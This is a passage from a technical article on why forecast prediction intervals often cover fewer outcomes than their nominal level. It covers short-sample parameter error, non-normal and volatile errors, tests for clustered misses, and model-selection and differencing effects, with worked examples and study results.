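variance = h × sigma² × (1 + h/(T − 1)).

For Hyndman's example of 50 observations and a horizon of 40, the widening factor is √(1 + 40/49) = 1.35. (The earlier figure of 1.34 comes from the textbook formula, which has T in place of T − 1.) Leaving out the drift error cuts coverage to about 85 percent. If the forecaster also divides by the number of residuals when estimating the standard deviation and keeps the 1.96 multiplier, coverage falls to about 84 percent, so nearly all the shortfall with 50 observations comes from the drift error.

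The effect of the correction depends on the forecast horizon h relative to the length of the series T. If h is at most a tenth of T − 1, the correction widens the interval by less than 5 percent, and coverage without it stays near 94 percent. If h equals T − 1, the correction widens the interval by 41 percent, and coverage without it falls to 83 percent. Even with 200 observations, the uncorrected interval for a forecast 100 steps ahead has only 89 percent coverage.

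For the shop's December forecast, the refined rule gives a point forecast of 105.5 and an uncorrected interval of ± 16.9. Dividing by 7 widens the interval by 7 percent, the t multiplier by 21 percent and the drift term by 17 percent. Together they widen it by about half, to ± 25.5, or 80 to 131. The uncorrected interval would cover about 84 percent of outcomes.

### Autoregressions

The drift case is easy because the shock weights are all 1 whatever the drift is, so the estimated drift only shifts the point forecast. In a first-order autoregression, the estimated φ enters the forecast as φ^h and also determines the weights, so an error in φ affects both the centre and the width of the interval.

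Least squares also underestimates a positive φ in short series, on average by roughly (1 + 3φ)/T when the mean of the series is unknown too. With φ = 0.9 and 30 observations, a typical estimate is about 0.78. The estimated sigma_h then levels off at 1.6 × sigma at long horizons, instead of the true 2.3 × sigma. A nominal 90 percent interval based on this estimate would cover about 75 percent of outcomes, even before allowing for the error in the point forecast.

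Helske and Nyblom (2015), in *Improved Frequentist Prediction Intervals for Autoregressive Models by Simulation*, first tested the regression formula above on one-step forecasts. The formula isn't strictly valid for an autoregression, because the explanatory variables are the series' own past values. They simulated 50,000 series of 30 observations for each of several values of φ. Normal intervals with a nominal level of 90 percent covered less than 88 percent of outcomes, even with the corrected divisor for sigma. This is about what the regression formula predicts for two coefficients and 30 observations. Intervals with the t multiplier and the extra term covered very nearly 90 percent, and still covered 89.4 percent at φ = 0.9.

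Beyond one step no such formula exists, so Helske and Nyblom used a Bayesian simulation, which treats the unknown coefficients as random quantities whose distribution reflects what the data reveal about them. It has four steps:

1. Draw a value of sigma by dividing the sum of squared residuals by a random number from a chi-squared distribution with the right degrees of freedom, and taking the square root.
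2. Draw a set of coefficients from a normal distribution centred on the least squares estimates, with a spread proportional to that sigma.
3. For each draw, compute the h-step forecast and sigma_h, and from them the probability that the future value falls below some limit b. Average this probability over all draws.
4. Find the value of b at which the average is 5 percent and the value at which it is 95 percent. These are the ends of a 90 percent interval.

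The result is a mixture of many normal distributions with different centres and widths, and its limits are usually wider than those of the single normal distribution based on the best estimates.

A Bayesian calculation also needs a prior, which is a distribution for the unknowns before any data are observed. Helske and Nyblom chose theirs by checking how often the resulting intervals contained the outcome in repeated simulated series, as a non-Bayesian would. This approach has a good precedent in the simpler case of independent normal data, where Tian and colleagues prove that a prior proportional to 1/sigma gives prediction limits with exactly the nominal coverage.

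For a first-order autoregression with 30 observations and horizons up to ten steps, the Bayesian intervals had coverage closer to 90 percent than the plug-in intervals. Helske and Nyblom then tested nine second-order autoregressions. When correlations fade slowly, plug-in coverage was very poor at long horizons, and Bayesian coverage also fell short, though by much less. When the series tends to swing from one side of its average to the other, coverage changed little with the horizon. Plug-in coverage stayed clearly below 90 percent, and Bayesian coverage was at or slightly above it.

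With 100 observations, φ = 0.5 and a horizon of ten, the plug-in interval roughly reached its nominal coverage. Helske and Nyblom do not offer a general cutoff, because it would depend on the length of the series, the horizon, the number of past values in the model and the coefficients. They suggest using the simulation by default, since it takes little computing time and rarely does worse than the plug-in interval. The R package *tsPI* applies the same approach to ARIMA models and to structural models, which build a series from components such as a level and a seasonal pattern. Hansen (2006) proposed a simpler adjustment that moves the ends of the interval outward by a factor based on the sampling variance of the estimates.

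### Holt-Winters forecasts

Seasonal methods have many more numbers to estimate. Snyder, Ord and Koehler (1997), in *Prediction Intervals for ARIMA Models*, measured the effect of this on the additive Holt-Winters method. They generated series from the model behind the method, with normal shocks, so that any problems came from estimation alone. The series started at a level of 100 and grew by 2 per period. They had a seasonal swing of either 30 or zero, and the shocks had a standard deviation of 5 or 20. The smoothing constants were either all zero, or 0.1 for the trend and the seasonal pattern and 0.2 or 0.8 for the level. Each forecast covered the next two years, with nominal levels of 90, 95 and 99 percent.

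They compared four kinds of interval:

- a rule of thumb from a forecasting textbook;
- the plug-in interval, with maximum likelihood estimates;
- a linear approximation, which adds a variance term for the error in the smoothing constants but still treats sigma as known;
- a Bayesian simulation, which draws sigma and the smoothing constants from approximate distributions, resets negative constants to zero, and simulates future values from each draw.

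Snyder and colleagues report a coverage index, which is actual coverage divided by nominal coverage. Their results by series length pool the three nominal levels, which average 94.7 percent, so multiplying the index by 94.7 gives approximate coverage in percent:

| Series | Rule of thumb | Plug-in | Linear approximation | Bayesian simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly, 16 observations | 62 | 64 | 80 | 84 |
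| Quarterly, 36 observations | 77 | 79 | 84 | 86 |
| Quarterly, 72 observations | 85 | 87 | 90 | 90 |
| Monthly, 36 observations | 39 | 72 | 79 | 91 |
| Monthly, 72 observations | 72 | 85 | 88 | 90 |

Coverage of the plug-in intervals falls 30 points short of the nominal average with 16 quarterly observations, 16 points short with 36, and 8 points short with 72. The Bayesian intervals are 20 points closer to the nominal average at 16 observations, but only 3 points closer at 72. Each row comes from only 120 simulated series, so individual figures could easily be off by a few points.

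The index values for the 95 percent level alone can be converted exactly to coverage rates. Over all lengths and horizons, plug-in intervals covered 76 percent of outcomes for quarterly series and 78 percent for monthly ones, while the Bayesian intervals covered 86 and 90 percent. Hyndman found coverage of 71 to 87 percent for exponential smoothing on real series. Short samples alone can therefore produce undercoverage of that size, although these results do not prove that they caused it in Hyndman's series.

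In the quarterly series, plug-in coverage fell steadily with the horizon, from about 83 percent one quarter ahead to 74 percent eight quarters ahead. In the monthly series, it fell from 78 percent one month ahead to 73 percent at three to six months, then rose to 83 percent at 24 months. Snyder and colleagues conclude that undercoverage gets worse at longer horizons, but their monthly results don't fit that conclusion.

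Plug-in intervals had the lowest coverage for series with a fast-moving level (a smoothing constant of 0.8), at 72 percent for quarterly and 71 percent for monthly data. The Bayesian intervals for these series covered 81 and 85 percent.

The Bayesian intervals still fall short of nominal coverage because Snyder and colleagues simulate the uncertainty in sigma and the smoothing constants but treat the starting level, trend and seasonal pattern as known, although they estimate these from the first three years of data. That omission should matter most when the smoothing constants are zero, because the method then never updates its starting values. Yet the Bayesian intervals came closest to nominal coverage in these series. This is probably because the simulation can only raise a smoothing constant above zero, which makes the intervals too wide and partly offsets the narrowness caused by treating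 the starting values as known.

### How many observations are enough?

Chatfield considers the whole effect, which is of order 1/n, minor in most applications and expects it to be smaller than the effects of outliers and of choosing the wrong model. Chatfield advises that substituting estimates into the usual formula is normally adequate, except for samples below about 50, where the effect "could be non-trivial", especially for models with many parameters and long horizons.

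For models with one or two coefficients and short horizons, the calculations above support Chatfield. One-step coverage falls short by one or two percentage points at 50 observations and by less than one at 100. *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* has a similar result for an ARIMA(1,1,1) model. Ellis simulated 10,000 series from this model, fitted it to 90 observations of each and forecast ten steps. When the software was given the correct structure, coverage was only just below the nominal 80 and 95 percent. Coverage was clearly worse when the software had to choose the structure, which is a separate problem from estimating the standard deviation.

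For seasonal models, 50 observations are too few. An additive quarterly Holt-Winters model has about eight numbers to estimate, including a level, a trend, three free seasonal amounts and three smoothing constants. A monthly one has about 16. With these counts, the regression calculation gives one-step coverage of 71, 87 and 92 percent for quarterly series of 16, 36 and 72 observations, and 76 and 88 percent for monthly series of 36 and 72. Snyder and colleagues' plug-in results are three to eight points lower in every case, which is plausible because they are averages over two years of horizons. The count of fitted numbers explains most of the shortfall in coverage, and a forecaster can estimate it in advance. Ten observations per fitted number give one-step coverage of roughly 89 to 92 percent, and twenty give 92 to 94. A monthly Holt-Winters model needs 320 observations, or almost 27 years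 of data, to have twenty per fitted number.

A recent simulation suggests that less data is enough. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, generated series from nine known processes and forecast 12 steps ahead. Averaged over the processes, nominal 80 percent intervals from classical methods such as ARIMA and exponential smoothing covered less than 80 percent of outcomes with 24 observations and at least 80 percent with 96 or more. However, one process with a sudden jump in level raises these averages, because the jump inflated the estimated sigma so much that the classical intervals covered 97 percent or more.

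Ebrahim and colleagues also ran TimesFM-3, a large neural network from Google that was trained on many other series and is not refitted to the new one. Its average coverage was between 80 and 83 percent at every length, including 24 observations, as one might expect from a method that does not have to estimate its coefficients from a short series. Coverage again varied widely across individual combinations of process and length, from 58 to 92 percent.

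Helske and Nyblom fitted first-order autoregressions to annual economic growth in the United Kingdom and Spain from 1962 to 2001 and forecast the next ten years with 90 percent intervals. If the fitted models were correct, plug-in coverage ten years ahead would be 88 percent for the UK and 85 percent for Spain, compared with 91 and 89 percent for the Bayesian intervals. For Spain, the plug-in interval for the tenth year was −0.4 to 7.5 percent growth, and the Bayesian interval was −1.1 to 8.0, about 15 percent wider. A different prior that had also performed well in their simulations moved the upper limit to 9.8, so the choice of prior can also matter with 40 years of data.

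During the financial crisis, growth in 2009 fell below both intervals in both countries. Helske and Nyblom would have had to set the nominal level at 99.8 percent for the UK and 99.2 percent for Spain for the intervals to reach the 2009 figures.

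## When forecast errors are not normal

A short series lowers coverage even when the shocks are normal. Shocks are often not normal, and the interval of ±1.96 standard deviations can then go wrong in three ways. If the errors are skewed, the largest ones fall mostly on one side of the forecast. If they have heavy tails, very large errors are more common than under the normal distribution. If their spread changes over time, an interval of constant width is too wide in some periods and too narrow in others.

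Skewed errors are common in series that cannot fall below zero and that grow by a percentage, such as national income or a company's revenue. Suppose revenue is 500 and is equally likely to be multiplied or divided by 1.2 next year. It then rises by 100 or falls by about 83. Chatfield reports that fitting a model with additive errors to an annual economic series of this kind typically leaves residuals skewed to the right.

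Heavy tails often come from occasional outliers. Weekly sales of a shampoo may vary by a few percent for months and then triple during a supermarket promotion. Heavy tails can also come from a spread that changes over time, as it does in daily returns on shares and currencies (the percentage changes in their prices). Large moves in either direction tend to follow large moves, and quiet weeks tend to follow quiet weeks, which is called volatility clustering.

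### Coverage when only the shape is wrong

To isolate the effect of shape, suppose the forecast is unbiased and the forecaster knows the true standard deviation of the errors. The only mistake is taking the multiplier from the normal distribution. The table gives the actual coverage, in percent, for four other error distributions.

| Error distribution | Nominal 50 | Nominal 80 | Nominal 95 | Nominal 99 |
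|---|---|---|---|---|
| t with 3 degrees of freedom | 67.3 | 88.7 | 95.7 | 97.9 |
| Laplace | 61.5 | 83.7 | 93.7 | 97.4 |
| Exponential | 53.5 | 89.8 | 94.8 | 97.2 |
| Normal with 5 percent outliers | 65.7 | 91.0 | 96.8 | 97.8 |

The t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom has very heavy tails. The Laplace distribution is symmetric, with a sharp peak and tails that shrink more slowly than the normal's. A Laplace error lies within z standard deviations of zero with probability 1 − e^(−√2 × z), which is 0.937 at z = 1.96. In the last row, one shock in 20 on average comes from a normal distribution five times as wide as the usual one.

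The exponential row shows the effect of extreme skewness. The error is an exponential variable with mean 1, shifted down by 1, so it has a standard deviation of 1 and never falls below −1. It therefore cannot fall below the 95 percent interval's lower limit of −1.96. A miss occurs only when the exponential variable exceeds 2.96, which has probability e^(−2.96), or 5.2 percent. Coverage is 94.8 percent, almost exactly the nominal level, but every miss is on the high side.

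At 95 percent, coverage changes by less than two points under all four distributions. A few very large errors raise the standard deviation, which widens the interval. It then covers more of the ordinary errors but misses more of the extreme ones, and the two effects nearly cancel at around two standard deviations. At 50 and 80 percent the extra width has the larger effect, so the intervals cover too much. At 99 percent the extreme errors matter more, and the miss rate is 2.1 to 2.8 percent instead of 1. For t errors with 3 degrees of freedom, the correct 99 percent multiplier is 3.37, compared with 2.58 for normal errors.

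Other distributions could reduce coverage further, but the loss is limited if they have a single peak. By the Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality, a single-peaked distribution has at most 4/(9z²) of its probability more than z standard deviations from its mean, provided z is above about 1.63. At z = 1.96 that is 11.6 percent. So if the forecast is unbiased and the standard deviation is right, a 95 percent normal interval covers at least 88.4 percent of outcomes for any single-peaked error distribution.

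Measured coverage is often lower than that. *Forecasting accuracy and system complexity* (Makridakis, 1995) reports figures from an earlier study of the M-Competition, a contest of forecasting methods on 1,001 real series. In that study, 17 percent of outcomes fell outside the 95 percent intervals one step ahead, and 26 percent did six steps ahead. Non-normal shape can't account for this by itself, so the standard deviations must have been too small or the forecasts biased. The earlier study, *Confidence intervals* (Makridakis, Hibon and colleagues, 1987), also found that the share of observations outside the intervals was close to nominal in the data used for fitting. There the standard deviation matches the errors by construction, so the errors' shape evidently had little effect on coverage.

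The shape of the error distribution can still do harm indirectly, by making the standard deviation hard to estimate. In the outlier example, the standard deviation is 1 for the usual shocks and 1.48 overall. A forecaster with only 20 observations has a 36 percent chance of seeing no outliers. The estimate will then be near 1, and the 95 percent interval will cover about 92 percent of outcomes instead of 96.8. Chatfield also mentions that an outlier close to the forecast origin can distort the point forecast. For example, a naive forecast made in the week of the shampoo promotion centres the interval on three times normal sales.

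Non-normal errors also make the misses larger. Errors that cross the upper 95 percent limit overshoot it by an average of 0.38 standard deviations if they are normal, 0.71 if they are Laplace, 1.0 if they are exponential and 1.1 if they follow a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. For the shop's October forecast, with a standard deviation of 5 units, the average overshoot would be about 2 units with normal errors and nearly 6 with the t errors. That difference would matter to a shop that can absorb a shortage of 2 units but not one of 6, even if coverage were exactly 95 percent.

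### Errors several steps ahead

The h-step error is a weighted sum of shocks. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent shocks of similar size is closer to normal than any one of them. Skewness measures how fast this happens. It is the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation, and equals 0 for the normal distribution and 2 for the exponential. With the shock weights w_j from the formula for sigma_h,

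skewness of the h-step error = skewness of a shock × (1 + w_1³ + … + w_(h−1)³) / (1 + w_1² + … + w_(h−1)²)^1.5.

For a random walk, every weight is 1, so the h-step error has 1/√h of the one-step skewness. With exponential shocks, skewness falls from 2 at one step to 0.58 at twelve. At twelve steps, the 95 percent interval covers 95.4 percent of outcomes, with 3.8 percent above the upper limit and 0.7 percent below the lower one. The imbalance is smaller than at one step, but outcomes above the interval are still about five times as common as outcomes below it.

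Forecast errors from other models approach the normal more slowly because their shocks have unequal weights. In simple exponential smoothing with α = 0.3, the latest shock has weight 1 and all the others have weight 0.3, so the latest one dominates and skewness at twelve steps is still 0.92. For the autoregression with φ = 0.8, skewness is 0.89 at twelve steps and stays above 0.88 at every horizon because only the last few shocks matter.

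Percentage growth has the opposite effect. Suppose the logarithm of sales follows a random walk with normal shocks whose standard deviation is 0.10, or roughly 10 percent a month. The errors in the logarithm add up and stay normal, but sales are the exponential of that sum, so they have a lognormal distribution whose skewness grows with the variance of the sum. The skewness is 0.30 one month ahead, 1.12 after 12 months and 1.70 after 24. A skewness of 0.30 is easy to overlook, since a forecaster would need about 260 residuals before it was two standard errors from zero.

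### Intervals on a log scale

Logarithms turn percentage growth into addition, so a forecaster can build a normal interval for the logged series and then convert it back. For example, suppose a company has revenue of 200 this year, and the logarithm of its revenue rises by 0.05 a year on average, with independent normal shocks of standard deviation 0.10. The forecaster wants a 95 percent interval for revenue in ten years and, for simplicity, knows these numbers exactly.

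1. The logarithm of 200 is 5.298. Ten years of growth add 0.5, so the forecast of the logarithm is 5.798.
2. The standard deviation of its ten-step error is 0.10 × √10 = 0.316, which gives a margin of 1.96 × 0.316 = 0.620.
3. The interval for the logarithm runs from 5.179 to 6.418.
4. Taking exponentials gives an interval for revenue from 177 to 613, with a point forecast of 330.

The interval extends 153 below the point forecast and 283 above it, a factor of 1.86 in each direction. It keeps its 95 percent probability because the exponential function is increasing, so future revenue lies between 177 and 613 exactly when its logarithm lies between 5.179 and 6.418.

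Converting the point forecast back from logs gives 330, which is the median outcome. The mean is higher, at 347, because the high outcomes lie further from the median than the low ones. The general correction is to multiply the median by e^(v/2), where v is the variance of the log forecast error, here 0.1. Chatfield notes that forecasters rarely make this correction. It matters to anyone who adds forecasts together, because the mean of a total is the sum of the means, which isn't generally true of medians.

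A forecaster could instead put a symmetric normal interval around the average of 347, using the correct standard deviation of 112. That interval runs from 126 to 567 and covers 95.5 percent of outcomes, as expected from the shape calculations, but revenue exceeds the upper limit 4.3 percent of the time and falls below the lower limit 0.1 percent of the time. A company using the upper limit to plan capacity would have a figure that is 46 too low. From the 24th year onwards, the symmetric interval includes negative revenue.

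When the uncertainty is small relative to the level of the series, logs make little difference. The shop's December interval of 87 to 121, for example, becomes 88 to 122. Logs also can't be used directly on series that contain zeros, such as weekly sales of a slow-moving product. If the shocks are additive, a log model builds in skewness that the series doesn't have.

### Checking residuals, and what forecast errors look like

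Forecasters usually check for normality by looking at a histogram of the residuals, or by plotting the sorted residuals against the values expected from a sorted normal sample. Normal residuals lie close to a straight line on that plot. The Shapiro–Wilk test is based on the same comparison. Another common test combines the skewness of the residuals with their kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are. Neither test helps much with short series. In samples of 30 normal observations, the skewness has a standard deviation of about 0.4, so moderate skewness in a sample that small is weak evidence that the errors are not normal.

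Residuals that pass a normality test can also be a poor guide to forecast errors. Makridakis and Winkler (1989), in *Sampling Distributions of Post‐Sample Forecasting Errors*, compared the distributions of errors on the fitting data with those of real forecast errors and described the discrepancies as "quite large and somewhat variable". Makridakis later cited this work as evidence that forecast errors do not ordinarily share the properties of the residuals, even when the residuals are random and normal with a constant spread. He also reports that the correlation between how well a model fitted and how well it forecast was only about 0.2 for the first three steps and fell to zero by the twelfth.

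Barrow and Kourentzes (2016), in *Distributions of forecasting errors of forecast combinations*, studied weekly sales of 229 household and personal care products from a British manufacturer. They fitted six standard methods, including exponential smoothing and ARIMA, to the first 104 weeks and forecast the remaining 69 weeks one, three and five weeks ahead. They also tested 13 ways of combining the six forecasts. With every method except the naive one, the errors were normal by the Shapiro–Wilk test for considerably fewer than half of the products. The errors were skewed and heavy-tailed. Combining forecasts raised the share of products with normal errors, but only to around 40 percent.

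The errors on the held-out weeks passed the normality test more often than the residuals did. This may not mean they were closer to normal, because a test with 69 observations is less likely to reject normality than one with 104.

Barrow and Kourentzes also calculated safety stock, the extra stock a company holds in case demand exceeds the forecast. For exponential smoothing and a 95 percent chance of meeting demand, the normal formula gave 0.99 times average weekly sales, compared with 1.11 from the percentiles of the residuals and 1.16 from the forecast errors on the held-out weeks. Most of the gap was therefore already present in the fitting data. The formula was also too low at the 80 percent level, giving 0.51 against 0.66 from the residuals. Heavy tails or right skewness would normally make it too high there, as it is for all four distributions in the coverage table, so something besides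 the shape of the error distribution probably contributed to the gap.

Vávra (2018), in *Assessing Distributional Properties of Forecast Errors*, tested whether the errors in survey forecasts of economic growth and inflation for the G7 countries were normal. The forecasts were for one to six quarters ahead, with 84 errors for each country, variable and horizon. Ordinary normality tests assume independent observations, but successive multi-step errors are far from independent because they share most of their shocks. Vávra therefore simulated series with normal shocks and the same correlation as the real errors, to find how large the test statistic would be by chance.

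At the 10 percent significance level, Vávra rejected normality in 52 percent of cases for growth and 26 percent for inflation. Vávra rejected symmetry in only 5 and 10 percent of cases, no more than expected by chance, and concluded that the main problem was heavy tails. The evidence for symmetry is weak, however, because in Vávra's own simulations with 100 strongly correlated observations, the test detected clearly skewed distributions only 19 to 35 percent of the time. The evidence against normality is stronger because the test would rarely reject normality by accident.

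Spiliotis, Nikolopoulos and Assimakopoulos (2019), in *Tales from tails*, measured the mean absolute percentage error of eleven methods on each of about 13,000 business and economic series. The distribution of these averages was far from normal and close to lognormal. For exponential smoothing on the 3,003 series of the M3 forecasting competition, half of the averages were below 7.8 percent and a tenth were above 31 percent. An average of absolute errors cannot be negative, so its distribution is bound to be skewed to the right. The result shows how much harder some series are to forecast than others, but it doesn't give the shape of the errors for any one series.

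### When the spread changes over time

A standard model of volatility clustering is GARCH, in which each day's variance depends on the previous day's variance and squared error. Lopez (1998), in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, uses a version with normal shocks:

variance tomorrow = 0.075 + 0.10 × (today's error)² + 0.85 × (today's variance).

The average variance is 0.075/(1 − 0.95) = 1.5. A forecaster who assumes constant variance would therefore use a standard deviation of 1.22 and a 95 percent margin of ±2.40 for the next day's return.

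Suppose today's variance is 1.5 and the market falls by 4. Tomorrow's variance is then 0.075 + 1.6 + 1.275 = 2.95, and the margin of ±2.40 covers only 84 percent of outcomes. In a quiet period with a variance of 0.8, the same margin covers 99 percent. After the fall, the gap between the variance and its average shrinks by 5 percent a day, so it halves in about two weeks. The intervals therefore stay too narrow for many days, when people are most likely to rely on them.

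The effect is weaker at long horizons. For the total return over the ten days after the fall, the expected variance is 26.6, compared with 15 if the spread is assumed constant. If the total is roughly normal, the constant-spread interval covers about 86 percent of outcomes. Over 100 days it covers about 93 percent, because the variance is close to its average for most of that time.

Mixing calm and turbulent days produces heavy tails even though every shock in this model is normal, so a histogram of returns can't distinguish a changing spread from shocks that are themselves heavy-tailed. The squared residuals of neighbouring days can, because they are correlated when the spread changes slowly but not when the shocks are independent and heavy-tailed. If the spread is changing, a larger multiplier for heavy tails doesn't match the interval width to current conditions, because it widens every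 interval by the same proportion.

### Testing whether misses cluster

Average coverage can hide this problem. In *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, Christoffersen (1998) objected that most of the literature tested only average coverage, implicitly assuming that errors had a constant spread even where that was clearly false. He proposed testing conditional coverage, which requires the chance of a miss to equal the nominal rate at every date, given what the forecaster knew at the time.

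Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, explains how to test value-at-risk, a limit that a bank's trading loss should exceed only, say, 1 percent of the time. This limit defines a one-sided prediction interval. The forecaster records a 1 for each day the outcome falls outside the interval and a 0 for every other day. If the intervals are right, the share of 1s matches the nominal miss rate, and a 1 today does not change the chance of a 1 tomorrow.

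Suppose a forecaster has 95 percent intervals for one day ahead and sorts 500 pairs of successive days by what happened on each:

| | Next day inside | Next day missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a day inside | 455 | 20 | 4.2% |
| After a miss | 20 | 5 | 20% |

There are 25 misses in 500 next days, exactly 5 percent, so a test of average coverage finds nothing wrong. But a miss is almost five times as likely after another miss. To judge whether this could be chance, the test compares the probability of the data under two separate miss rates with their probability under a single rate of 5 percent. Twice the logarithm of the ratio is

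2 × [5 ln(0.20/0.05) + 20 ln(0.80/0.95) + 20 ln(0.042/0.05) + 455 ln(0.958/0.95)] = 7.6.

If misses were independent, this statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5 percent of the time, so the forecaster rejects independence. A similar statistic for average coverage is zero here because the overall miss rate is exactly 5 percent. Christoffersen's joint test compares the sum of the two statistics with 5.99. The sum is 7.6, so the intervals also fail this test.

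The bank capital rules that Campbell describes depended only on the number of misses. A bank with four or fewer losses beyond its 1 percent limit in 250 trading days faced no increase in its capital requirement, even if they came on successive days. Campbell argues that such a streak may be a worse sign than more misses spread evenly over time, because the bank has less chance to recover between losses.

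The test looks only at adjacent days, so it can overlook misses that come two or three days apart. A later test by Christoffersen and Pelletier uses the waiting times between misses instead. Both need many misses. Lopez simulated 1,000 samples of 250 days from the GARCH model above and tested 1 percent loss limits that used the correct average variance but held it constant. The test of average coverage rejected these limits in 21 percent of samples, and the joint test rejected them in 25 percent. These rates are low because only two or three misses are expected in a year.

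Misses cluster in forecasts several steps ahead even when the intervals are perfect. If twelve-month forecasts of a random walk are made in successive months, their errors share eleven of their twelve shocks, so one large shock can cause a run of misses. The forecaster can avoid this by testing only every twelfth forecast, since those errors have no shocks in common. Ten years of monthly forecasts then provide just ten outcomes, which is too few for a useful test of clustering.

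## When the model is wrong or the series changes

A forecaster who knows which model generated the data can correct for a short series or non-normal shocks. In practice nobody knows the model, so the forecaster picks one, usually because it fits the past well, and computes intervals as if it were the true model. The series may also start to behave differently. Either problem can make the true sigma_h much larger than the formula gives, or move the centre of the interval away from the outcome.

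### Choosing a model by its fit

Fitting a model makes the residuals smaller, on average, than the true errors, and dividing the sum of squared residuals by T − p instead of T corrects for that. But p counts only the coefficients in the final model, not the ones the forecaster tried and dropped. Suppose a forecaster has 40 observations of pure noise and 20 unrelated candidate predictors. Five predictors picked in advance would lower the residual variance by 12.5 percent on average, which the divisor corrects. The five that happen to fit best lower it by about 35 percent. They also make the forecasts worse by adding five chance patterns to each one. Nominal 95 percent intervals one step ahead cover about 85 percent of outcomes with these five predictors, compared with 93 percent for the five picked in advance.

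Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, describes a simulation by Adams that tested 114 ways of building a regression on data whose predictors were unrelated to the outcome. The p-value for the overall fit should have averaged 0.5, but it averaged below 0.01 for every procedure that selected variables by their fit.

Chatfield (1996) points out in *Model uncertainty and forecast accuracy* that the usual least squares theory does not apply when forecasters use the same data to choose a model and to fit it. Chatfield also finds it illogical that forecasters search through many models, admitting that they don't know the right one, and then compute intervals as if they did.

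In *Time series forecasting with neural networks*, Faraway and Chatfield illustrate this with monthly totals of international airline passengers from 1949 to 1960. They fitted each model to the first 132 months and forecast each of the last 12 one month ahead. Their networks predict a month from selected earlier months, the inputs, using "hidden units" that each apply a curved function to a weighted sum of the inputs. The weights are the fitted parameters. This table compares the standard deviation of the residuals, already corrected for the number of parameters, with the typical error in the test year, both in thousands of passengers.

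| Inputs (months back) | Hidden units | Parameters | Residuals | Test errors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 12 | 2 | 9 | 14.4 | 16.8 | 1.2 |
| 1, 12, 13 | 1 | 6 | 10.2 | 20.4 | 2.0 |
| 1, 12, 13 | 4 | 21 | 9.3 | 22.7 | 2.4 |
| 1 to 13 | 2 | 31 | 9.1 | 24.3 | 2.7 |
| 1 to 13 | 4 | 61 | 6.7 | 30.6 | 4.6 |
| Seasonal ARIMA model | none | 2 | 9.5 | 19.0 | 2.0 |

Of the 13 networks fitted to the passenger totals, the one with 61 parameters had the smallest residuals and the largest one-step test errors. If its errors were normal, a 95 percent interval based on its residuals would cover only a third of outcomes. A forecaster could easily have chosen this network because it had the best Akaike information criterion, a common score that rewards fit and penalises each parameter. The Bayesian information criterion, a similar score with a heavier penalty, was best for the network with six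 parameters.

Overfitting can't be the only reason the typical test error is about twice the residual standard deviation, because the ratio is also 2.0 for the ARIMA model, which has only two parameters. Part of the gap comes from growth in the series. Monthly traffic averaged 476,000 passengers in the test year, about 1.6 times its typical level in the years used for fitting. If errors are proportional to traffic, even a perfect model would have a ratio of about 1.6, and twelve test months are too few to distinguish 1.6 from 2.0. The rise in the ratio from 2.0 to 4.6 as the networks get larger is better evidence of overfitting, because every network was tested on the same year.

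### When the forecast is biased

A wrong model can also bias the forecast, which puts the interval in the wrong place. *Forecasting with Box-Jenkins Models*, course notes from Southern Methodist University, gives the mean squared forecast error as the variance of the error plus the square of the bias. Residuals reflect the bias at one step but not how it builds up over several steps.

Suppose the shop's sales rise by 3 units a month on average, with monthly shocks of standard deviation 5, and the shop keeps using the naive method. The monthly changes then have a root mean square of √(25 + 9) = 5.8, which the shop takes as sigma. One month ahead, its 95 percent intervals still cover 95 percent of outcomes, so checking coverage only at that horizon would not reveal the problem. Twelve months ahead, the forecast is 36 units too low on average, and the margin is only ± 40. From one month to twelve,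 the bias grows twelvefold, but the margin grows by a factor of √12, or about 3.5. Coverage falls to 86 percent at four months and 58 percent at twelve, and in almost every miss sales are above the interval.

### Whether to difference

Chatfield (1993), in *Calculating Interval Forecasts*, compares two models that both fitted the same series plausibly. One was a stationary AR(2) model, which predicts each value from the previous two, for a series that keeps returning to a fixed average. The other was an ARIMA(1,1,0) model, which predicts each change from the previous change and has no average to return to. The ARIMA intervals were much wider.

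The two models can be nearly the same equation. If half of each change carries over into the next, the ARIMA(1,1,0) model is

next value = 1.5 × latest value − 0.5 × value before that + shock.

The ARIMA model's coefficients, 1.5 and −0.5, add up to exactly 1. An AR(2) model for deviations from the average, with coefficients 1.4 and −0.45, has a sum of 0.95, so its series drifts back towards the average. Suppose sigma is 10 and the last two values were both 50 above average. The ARIMA model forecasts 50 above average for the next step and the AR(2) model forecasts 47.5. That difference of 2.5 is small next to shocks of 10. If the AR(2) model were true and a forecaster fitted the ARIMA model to a very long series, the residual standard deviation would be only about 2 percent larger than sigma.

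The long-horizon forecasts are far apart all the same:

| Steps ahead | 1 | 4 | 12 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sigma_h, AR(2) | 10 | 27 | 40 | 43 |
| sigma_h, ARIMA(1,1,0) | 10 | 31 | 64 | 95 |

A shock's effect fades to zero in the AR(2) model but is permanent in the ARIMA model. If the ARIMA model is true and the forecaster uses the AR(2) model, the intervals are too narrow. When the series starts above its average, they are also centred too low, because the AR(2) forecast falls back towards the average. From a starting point 50 above average, nominal 95 percent intervals cover about 72 percent of outcomes at 12 steps and 57 percent at 24. If the AR(2) model is true and the forecaster uses the ARIMA model, the intervals at 24 steps are more than twice as wide as they need to be.

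The choice between Chatfield's two models affected interval width much more than estimating parameters did. Chatfield considers the wider intervals more realistic, and warns against treating a wide interval as a sign that the modelling has failed. The example is weak evidence for differencing in general, because the series rose sharply near the end, perhaps unforeseeably, and any model with wider intervals would have looked better.

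Software usually chooses the model's structure automatically, including how many times to difference the series. Ellis's *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* simulated series that needed differencing once, and coverage was worse when the software had to choose the structure than when it was given the correct one. The shortfall grew with the horizon, and Ellis suspects that the main cause is choosing the wrong amount of differencing.

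The arithmetic is consistent with that explanation. With the coefficients Ellis used, the true sigma_10 is 8.4 times sigma. If the software chooses a stationary model with the same short-run pattern, in which 90 percent of the remaining deviation carries over at each step, it gives a sigma_10 of 5.8 times sigma. The narrower width alone lowers the coverage of a 95 percent interval to 93 percent at three steps and 82 percent at ten. Ellis expects worse results on real data than in the simulation, where the software was searching in the right family of models and nothing changed between the fitting period and the forecast.

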